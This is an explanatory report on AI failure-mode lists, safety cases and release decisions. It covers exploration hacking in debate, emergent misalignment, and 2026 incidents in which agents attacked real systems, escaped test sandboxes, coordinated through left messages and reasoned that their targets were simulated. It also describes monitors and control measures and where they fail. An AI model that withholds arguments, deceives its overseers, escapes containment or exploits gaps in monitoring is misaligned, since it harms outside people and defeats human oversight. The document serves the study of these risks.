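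In debate, the judge is the grader, so a debater may argue honestly because it believes judges reward honesty, and stop once it believes otherwise. A company could test for this by giving two copies of its debater opposite beliefs about what the judges prefer. Unlike the planted-flaw tests, this method doesn't require the debater to mistake a test for real work. But the debater must accept the documents used to instill the beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether more capable models will, because such models might notice that their beliefs have been altered.

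### Predicting which traits will spread

Test results also go out of date as training continues. A theory of how training changes a model's habits could help a developer predict which rare faults will become common. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it strengthened.

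Population genetics offers a mathematical version, the replicator equation. If a trait appears in a share p of a model's answers, and answers with the trait earn a more in reward on average than answers without it, then

rate of change of p = c × a × p × (1 − p),

where c is a constant that depends on the training method. When a is steady and positive, the odds of the trait grow exponentially. Suppose a trait starts in one answer in 1,000 and its odds double every 100 training steps. After 1,000 steps, it appears in about half of all answers. Yet 300 tests of the starting model would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing.

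Some evidence suggests that equations like this work on real training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fitting the constant on one run and predicting how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The developers used such predictions to suppress habits like unnecessary formatting. These habits are easy to count, but nobody knows how to do the same for arguments that a debater is deliberately holding back.

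The equation shows why exploration hacking could work. A winning argument earns more reward, so training should make the debater use it more often. If a debater uses the argument in one debate in a million and the odds double every 100 steps, it will use it in about half of its debates after 2,000 steps. But if it never uses the argument, p is zero and stays at zero. In practice, a very small p may be almost as bad, because a run of 100,000 debates would probably never include the argument, so training would have no chance to reward it.

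Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure and compare explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, also checked it on several training set-ups and models.

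Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because working out what the grader wants scores well on many kinds of task. More varied training could add to this if the habit carries over between tasks better than task-specific skills do. If 100,000 training episodes all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets as much practice as the general habit. If the same episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each trick gets about 100 episodes of practice, while the general habit can still benefit from all 100,000.

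This would be a problem for safety, because varied training is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson from narrow training. If it happened in debate, training on many subjects could favour a general skill at pleasing judges over knowledge of each subject. This possibility is a reason to measure reward-seeking at several points during varied training, and to doubt an early test that finds none.

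### Safety cases and their defeaters

A company would have to combine several of these kinds of evidence to argue that exploration hacking is rare. A safety case lays out the combination so that others can check it. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why that evidence is enough.

For debate, the claim might be that the debater withholds a winning argument in at most one debate in 1,000. The evidence could be 3,000 debates about programs with planted flaws, where the debater raised the flaw every time. An argument must then connect the evidence to the claim, for example that the planted flaws are as varied as real ones, that the debater cannot tell planted flaws from real ones, and that the company has not retrained the debater since the tests.

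A defeater is a reason why the case could be wrong. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, for example when an engineer finds several real debates in which the debater ignored a flaw it knew about. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the claim may still be true. For example, if the planted flaws turn out to be easy to recognise, 3,000 clean debates no longer support the claim. The Sleeper Agents study is a defeater of this second kind for any case that relies on safety training to have removed a hidden fault.

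The company can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, or narrow the claim. For example, if the planted flaws are recognisable only in long programs, it could limit the claim to short ones. A defeater that nobody can answer should stay in the case as an open doubt.

Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case is no substitute for a risk model, because it does not try to cover every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to feed into safety cases. Without a risk model, a company could write an excellent safety case about exploration hacking and miss that its judges prefer long answers.

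### Confidence and the burden of proof

A claim about a failure rate needs two numbers, the rate itself and the confidence that the true rate is no higher. Reporting only the rate hides how much the second number matters. Suppose a company is 95% confident that its debater fails at most once in 1,000 debates. If it knows nothing about the remaining 5%, it has to allow that the debater might then fail every time. The worst-case chance of failure in the next debate is

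0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001,

or about 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the doubt. Reducing the claimed rate to one in a million would barely change the total, so the company would do better to spend its effort on answering defeaters.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. The debate safety case holds only if all four of its main claims do. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each claim and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. If the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The 95% in the 3/n rule accounts only for sampling error in testing, so it should not be used as the level of confidence in the whole argument.

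A safety case can become a formality if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. They relied on that record instead of searching for the fault.

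One way to resist this is to place the burden of proof on the developer. British health and safety law has a similar rule, under which an employer prosecuted for failing to do everything reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The case for the same rule in AI is partly practical, since only the developer can run thousands of debates on a model it has not released. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers model the risks and independent experts audit the results.

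A developer can't be expected to refute every story that a critic invents. It is reasonable for critics to give reasons for listing a failure mode, and for the developer then to supply evidence for removing it. Few entries will be removed completely. It would be more accurate to record a bound and the conditions it applies to, such as "at most one in 1,000, with 95% confidence, for planted flaws in short programs, before the May retraining".

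### Fixed requirements and probabilities

Older industries rarely rely on probabilities alone to show that they are safe from their worst accidents. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks.

Rules for large passenger aircraft in the United States and Europe require any catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For example, a broken bolt must not cause a crash, even if engineers calculate that the bolt will break only once in ten billion hours.

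By the 3/n rule, showing through flight testing that catastrophic failures occur at most once per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts in fault trees. The requirement that no single failure be catastrophic gives some protection if those calculations are wrong.

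Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They do not have to estimate a failure probability. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These checks rely on people being able to read the program.

Nuclear regulation similarly combines fixed limits with probabilities. US rules for conventional water-cooled reactors have long required emergency cooling to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in specified accidents, even if a component of the cooling system fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses a benchmark of about one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor.

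| | Fixed requirement | Probability | What makes the fixed requirement checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | No single failure may be catastrophic | About one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Drawings of the parts and readable software |
| Water-cooled reactors | Fuel cladding stays below a set temperature in specified accidents | About one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage | Known physics and a specified cooling system |
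| Debate-trained agent | The debater never withholds a winning argument | At most one in 1,000 debates, in the example above | Nothing at present |

The last row describes the difficulty that Touzet and colleagues identify. Training fits billions or trillions of numbers to data, and developers have no blueprint that explains what each number does. An engineer therefore can't read the code to confirm that the debater will use every winning argument it finds. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues call for research on AI systems with provable parts and internal mechanisms that people can understand.

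Until then, a company can set fixed requirements mainly for what surrounds the model. Engineers can check that the data centre has no outside connection, that each run ends after 12 hours, and that the reset erases everything. These requirements limit how much damage a debater could do by withholding an argument, and they work whether or not the debater recognises a test. They don't make the approved research papers more trustworthy, because a paper with a flaw the debaters kept quiet about would leave the data centre by the permitted route.

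## How repeatable and complete the lists are

A company can only collect evidence about failure modes that somebody has written down. The debate safety case relies on an offline data centre, for example, and engineers will check for an internet connection only if it is on their list. It therefore matters whether a second team would have produced the same list, and whether the list contains what later goes wrong. Researchers have tested both in hospitals, where staff use FMEA to list possible mistakes in patient care. For AI, most of the evidence comes from experiments and accidents that surprised people.

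### Two hospital teams

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams each analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin in parallel. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team had seven members from the same group of English hospitals, including a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes.

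The teams mapped the process in much the same way. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each list lacked about two thirds of the other's entries. Shebl reached 17 only by sometimes matching one broad entry with two or more narrower ones. One team listed 21 causes and the other 32, but they shared only 10.

None of the 17 shared failures had the same risk priority number in both analyses. The table gives five of them.

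| Shared failure | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug is out of stock | 16 | 210 |
| Doctor does not check the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |

If the hospitals had decided to act on every failure scored above 150, they would have tackled one of the 17 shared failures using the first team's scores and 16 using the second team's. The teams also ranked the failures differently, which makes this gap more serious than if the second team were just stricter. The correlation between their rankings was only about 0.4, and with so few failures, even that could be chance. Their top fives had no failures in common.

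Some of the differences probably came from who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and included pharmacy review twice. Two teams reviewing debate might differ in the same way. Mathematicians would probably think of unstable arguments, and a network engineer would think of ways the data centre could end up online.

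This is a single comparison, and each team spent only about 42 hours of staff time on its analysis. The healthcare average is about 96 hours, according to figures Westgard (2012) quotes in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* from a review by the same researchers. A longer analysis might have produced more overlap. In that review, *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) advise against using FMEA scores to set priorities but consider it valuable for a team to map the process together.

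### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures neither team found. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If one team finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

For the hospital teams, this estimate is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. Together they listed 83 different failures, which leaves about 64 that neither team found.

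The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. But both teams tend to list the obvious failures, which makes the estimate too low. It can also be too high, if the teams describe the same failure so differently that nobody matches the two entries. The figure of 64 is therefore very uncertain, but the calculation can still serve as a warning that the lists are incomplete. If two lists of 50 have only five entries in common, the estimated total is 500, and each team has found only a tenth of it. If they have 45 in common, there may be few gaps, or the teams may think alike.

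*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. The lists covered 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither team had listed.

The teams met after staff had reported these incidents, so the comparison does not test whether FMEA can predict failures. In a way this makes the result worse, because the teams could have learned about omitted doses from their own hospitals' records. The lists may also have more gaps than these 22 incidents show. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a reporting system had recorded only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' notes.

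### Comparing FMEA with STPA

A second team using the same method may repeat the first team's omissions, so having it use a different method could be more useful. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to train door, anti-lock brake and traffic collision avoidance systems. The students covered a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA than with either of the other methods, but STPA took longer for people with little or no experience.

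The experiment supports adding STPA to an FMEA more than replacing one with the other, because STPA's higher count does not mean that it found everything the other methods did. The participants were students, so experienced engineers might get different results.

Standard STPA can leave gaps too. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends it to DeepSTPA, which also covers how developers build the machine-learning parts and what those parts do in detail. In a comparison on one system, standard STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complicated and took longer. DeepSTPA's own designers made the comparison, and a method that covers more commands will produce more entries, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

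Early machine learning research on these methods was about whether people would use them at all. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people between June and August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They introduced FMEA and STPA and asked for first impressions, usually in an hour that also covered the person's current work. Only two of the 30 were engineers. The interviews are a useful record of attitudes at the time, but they cannot show whether two teams would have written the same list.

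Language models can now draft a second list in minutes. Agreement between models would be weak evidence that a list is complete, though, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. A model's draft is probably most useful if people write their own list first and then look at what the model added. If they read the draft first, they may copy its omissions.

### A failure mode found by experiment

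Some failure modes are hard to think of by any method. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should rule over people. This effect, which became known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

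Hubinger's 2020 comparison of 11 proposals had no column for emergent misalignment. In hindsight, it could fit under inner alignment, but that heading is too broad to have prompted anyone to test whether training a model on bad code changes its advice on other subjects. Dung and Mai gave emergent misalignment its own column in October 2025, eight months after Betley's paper, and marked four of their seven techniques as vulnerable to it. A similar table made in 2024 would probably have missed this weakness, which affects more than half of the techniques.

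Later work found something similar in more realistic training. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an article about a November 2025 Anthropic paper, the company trained an experimental model on coding environments used to develop Claude, its AI assistant. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things.

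A discovery like this can also change entries already on a list. In the earlier debate example, the judges' bias towards long answers had a severity of 4. If debaters who learn to exploit that bias might also start misbehaving elsewhere, the team should raise the score. Raising it to 8 would double the risk priority number from 96 to 192.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times using seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm.

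In October, AISI (2026) followed this with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on the model's part in what happened. The technical study behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

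Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during the company's own tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces three of the cases to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

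A second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on 9 October and covers less serious conduct. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic itself attributes the more serious incidents to one failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The table below combines these causes with AISI's and shows where each would fit among Dung and Mai's seven failure modes.

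| Contributing cause | Named by | Place in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| The model was willing to do harm to complete a narrow task | Anthropic and AISI | Dangerous generalization |
| The model found poor reasons to carry on | Anthropic and AISI | Dangerous generalization, loosely |
| Faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible by permitted means | AISI | None |
| The tests had internet access, by choice or by mistake | Anthropic and AISI | None |
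| Nothing monitored the test as it ran | AISI | None |
| AISI did not reconsider an old risk judgement soon enough | AISI | Capability growth, loosely |

AISI's problem fits the capability growth column only loosely. That column is about whether a technique keeps working as AI improves, but AISI's problem was that its staff had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and kept to that decision when the models became more capable.

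Dung and Mai leave out testing and monitoring on purpose, but the gaps show what a developer would miss by using such a table alone. In fault-tree terms, an agent could harm outsiders only if it was willing to, had a route to them and met nothing that stopped it. The table covers only the first of these conditions.

STPA would have been more likely to raise the missing conditions, because its analysts ask what feedback the people running a test receive and how quickly they can act on it. At AISI, the unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic did not find one of its four incidents, which dated from January, until August.

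Existing lists already included some of what happened. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. Buhl and colleagues had also warned that separate runs of a debate-trained agent might coordinate. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Resetting the test environment would not have removed those messages, because they were on an outside website.

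This directly affects the debate safety case, because its offline data centre and its resets give protection only if the network is closed. Anthropic's tests were also described in their instructions as having no internet access. The list for debate should therefore include the failure mode "the offline data centre is online", along with a check that does not rely on anyone's description of the network.

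### Second analyses and second searches

AISI's study and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) independently analyse the same event and were published on the same day. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Possible explanations are improved training and greater awareness of being tested.

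The explanation affects how a team should score the failure. If training improved the models, the team can lower the occurrence score. If the models have become better at recognising tests, the team should leave that score unchanged and raise the detection score, because the tests have become less informative. A single analysis might have settled on one explanation without seriously considering the other. Both organisations also plan to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on outside reviews.

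Using different search methods can also uncover incidents that one method misses. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set while gathering records for METR.

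For the next search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for technical signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, instead of relying on its own idea of which tests had been online. It then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful check, but with so few, a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models' work, so it may share their blind spots, as the checker may in Buhl and colleagues' plan for debate. Having another company's model or a human team review a random sample of the transcripts would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

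### Correcting the list after an incident

A list can improve over time if each incident leads to a correction. The process could have four steps:

1. Find out whether the failure was already on the list. If it was, look for the fault in the checks. If not, ask which method should have raised it.
2. Add or reword an entry so that it covers similar failures as well.
3. Search old records for earlier cases.
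4. Change the system, test the change, and decide what will prompt the next review.

AISI's response included most of this. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and began auditing past ones for similar behaviour. It also began checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of them.

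Anthropic found more entries for the list by reviewing transcripts from its recent internal tests. These were several other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an action before it takes effect if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.

The release of a more capable model should prompt a review even if no incident has occurred, as AISI's outdated risk judgement shows. Shebl and colleagues similarly warn hospitals that an FMEA is valid only for a limited time because guidelines and technology change.

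A correction process also depends on somebody noticing the failure. AISI's agents set off an alert, but exploration hacking in debate would not. A company could partly make up for this by also treating any serious flaw that outside experts find in an approved research paper as an incident that triggers a review of the list.

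## Use in risk reports and release decisions

A list of failure modes makes a system safer only if somebody has to act on it. Each entry needs an owner, a safeguard and some evidence that the safeguard works. The company can then compare the remaining risk with a risk threshold, a level of risk it agreed in advance not to exceed.

### One failure mode of debate, from list to decision

Suppose a company has trained a coding assistant by debate and wants to sell it. Reviewers will check every program before a customer gets it. The company's list of failure modes includes people being unable to tell flawed programs from sound ones, which would weaken both the debate training and the review.

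The owner should be someone with the authority and budget to act on the problem. The head of the review team is a sensible choice, because that person can hire better reviewers or buy software that searches code for known kinds of flaws. Somebody else should judge the evidence, since the owner has an interest in reporting success.

Before any testing, the company sets its threshold at five seriously flawed programs reaching customers per year. It expects the assistant to write 20,000 short programs and 5,000 long ones a year, with a serious flaw in one of every 200. Outside experts then plant 200 flaws in programs of each kind and count how many the reviewers miss. (All these figures are invented.)

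| Programs | Flawed per year | Planted flaws missed | Flawed programs reaching customers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 1 |
| Long | 25 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 7.5 |

The total is 8.5 a year, so the company can't release the assistant for every kind of program, but it might still release it for short ones. Two misses in 200 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. That would mean about three flawed programs a year instead of one, which is still below five.

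However, the planted flaws may be easier to spot than the assistant's own. If reviewers miss the assistant's own flaws three times as often, the upper figure rises from three a year to about nine, and even the limited release exceeds the threshold. The company should therefore delay until it has tested its reviewers on real flaws. If those tests showed that the assistant had hidden some flaws on purpose, it would be reasonable to stop, because the assistant could choose flaws that reviewers miss, making the estimate nearly worthless.

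The threshold also has to apply to the total across all failure modes. If 30 failure modes each let through four flawed programs a year, a company that compared each one separately with the threshold of five would approve an assistant that delivers 120 a year. The company needs to add up the entries or give each failure mode a share of the five.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment rests on eight claims. A critic can deny each one separately, as with the four claims in the debate safety case. The table summarizes five of the eight and gives the failure mode that follows if each is false.

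| Claim | Failure mode if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model can do serious harm without anyone noticing |
| Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely | A model has harmful aims in most situations, and no test has revealed them |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low | A model does great damage in situations that nobody tested |
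| Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from the misalignment that remains | The safeguards miss it or react too late |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | There is a route to harm that nobody listed |

For the second claim, Anthropic relies on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training processes, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It describes the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each kind of evidence alone, but "very unlikely" overall. Weaker findings can support a stronger conclusion if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. These findings might be, because models that hide their aims well could mislead the testers of both earlier and current models.

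Anthropic also lists ways its assessment could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. These are defeaters, although Anthropic does not call them that, and publishing them gives outsiders a starting point for scrutinising the assessment.

Outside review has been uneven. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR. For the August report, Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, which is a weak check because the assessment is about Claude models. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, could have asked for an external review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not. He also found it odd that the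 report's main threats did not include cyberattacks.

The estimated risk has risen across the reports. Bowman and colleagues put the risk from misalignment at "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall risk at very low but higher than for previous models. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. The higher rating did not stop Anthropic from releasing the models.

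Anthropic limited the release of Mythos 5.1 because of a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It put safeguards on the public version, Fable, and offered Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it had vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors.

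The rating for automated research is harder to interpret. According to Webull, Anthropic rated this risk as low but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in the models. A result below the threshold means little once a test has reached its ceiling. The August report also revised the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a badly drawn threshold, but if it applies the new threshold in the same document, it should also show the result under the old one.

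### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's decisions depend on a model's stage of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release.

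| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards | Evidence OpenAI collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Containment and monitoring | Attempts by teams of its strongest models to break out |
| Internal deployment | Staff tools, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests for evading restrictions, and replays of past coding sessions |
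| External deployment | Public products | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Further tests, alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

OpenAI relies on containment during research because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm at that stage. It learned about some weaknesses in its containment from accidents. In July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As in AISI's test, supposedly separate agents had left each other messages, in this case on an internal service for software packages.

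Another escape shows why the speed of the response matters. In September, an agent in training used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the month before, describes a stricter rule for the company's most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in that class, stopping the work took about five times as long as the rule allows.

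OpenAI now stops such work automatically when its monitoring detects internet access, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. Neither measure would help much against exploration hacking in debate, which sets off no alert.

Monitoring also added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, according to an OpenAI estimate from August.

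### What would block a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI divides each category into three tiers of capability, except manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. For loss of control, one sign of the second tier is the ability to insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. A coding assistant that deliberately exploited its reviewers' weaknesses would fit that description.

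These tiers describe what a model could do, whereas the debate list mostly describes how a safeguard could fail. No tier includes a judge's preference for long answers, although that preference might be why a dangerous model passes its tests. Touzet and colleagues make the related criticism that the field treats capability scores as measures of risk rather than as inputs to a risk model. The same model is less dangerous in a sealed data centre than with access to a company's source code.

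A failure-mode list would fit naturally into the framework. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For debate, those conditions could include stronger debaters, longer arguments or a service shared between runs.

If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier, it treats the model as having reached it, which puts some of the burden of proof on OpenAI. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. Because it describes that level in words and relies on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, two careful reviewers could agree on a model's tier and still disagree about whether to release it.

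OpenAI's older rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, have two levels that require action. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

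The staff who do the assessments also matter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and still planned to release the model.

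Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was holding back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, also reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

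This is fairly good evidence that test results can change a release decision at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. But Jain's reported remarks do not identify the tests, the scores or the pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results. It is also unclear from the remarks whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay or the company's leaders decided on it themselves.

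OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Retesting after a failure is normal, but it creates another failure mode, because an unsafe version may eventually pass by luck. If a company tests five unsafe versions and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 41%. Developers may also learn to train models for the tests. A company can reduce both problems by keeping some tests in reserve and publishing how many versions it tried.

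OpenAI has also used safety evidence to decide whether to continue training. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

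### Keeping a model inside the company

A company's staff can still use a model that the company withholds from the public. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from external use of its models less likely than harm from internal use.

According to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), many employees at both companies no longer believed that their employer could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

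There is a reasonable case for internal use because the company knows every user, can watch the model closely and can shut it down quickly, and criminals cannot simply buy access. But an internal model may have access to the company's code, messages and research, so it could affect the training of its successors. Fewer outside researchers could find its faults. The company might also come to depend on the model and become less willing to turn it off.

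| Decision | A way it could still fail |
|---|---|
| Release with limits | Someone gets past the vetting or the safeguards |
| Delay | Staff keep using the model while they wait |
| Keep for internal use | The model influences research that few outsiders can check |
| Stop training | Existing models stay in use, and rivals may continue |

The research agent in Buhl and colleagues' debate-based safety case would never be sold, so a company that reviewed models only before public release would never review it. To address this gap, Google DeepMind in September 2025 extended the safety case reviews it held before external launches to some large-scale internal deployments.

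### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter agree to model the severe risks of their most advanced systems, set criteria for acceptable risk, and hold back or restrict any system that does not meet them.

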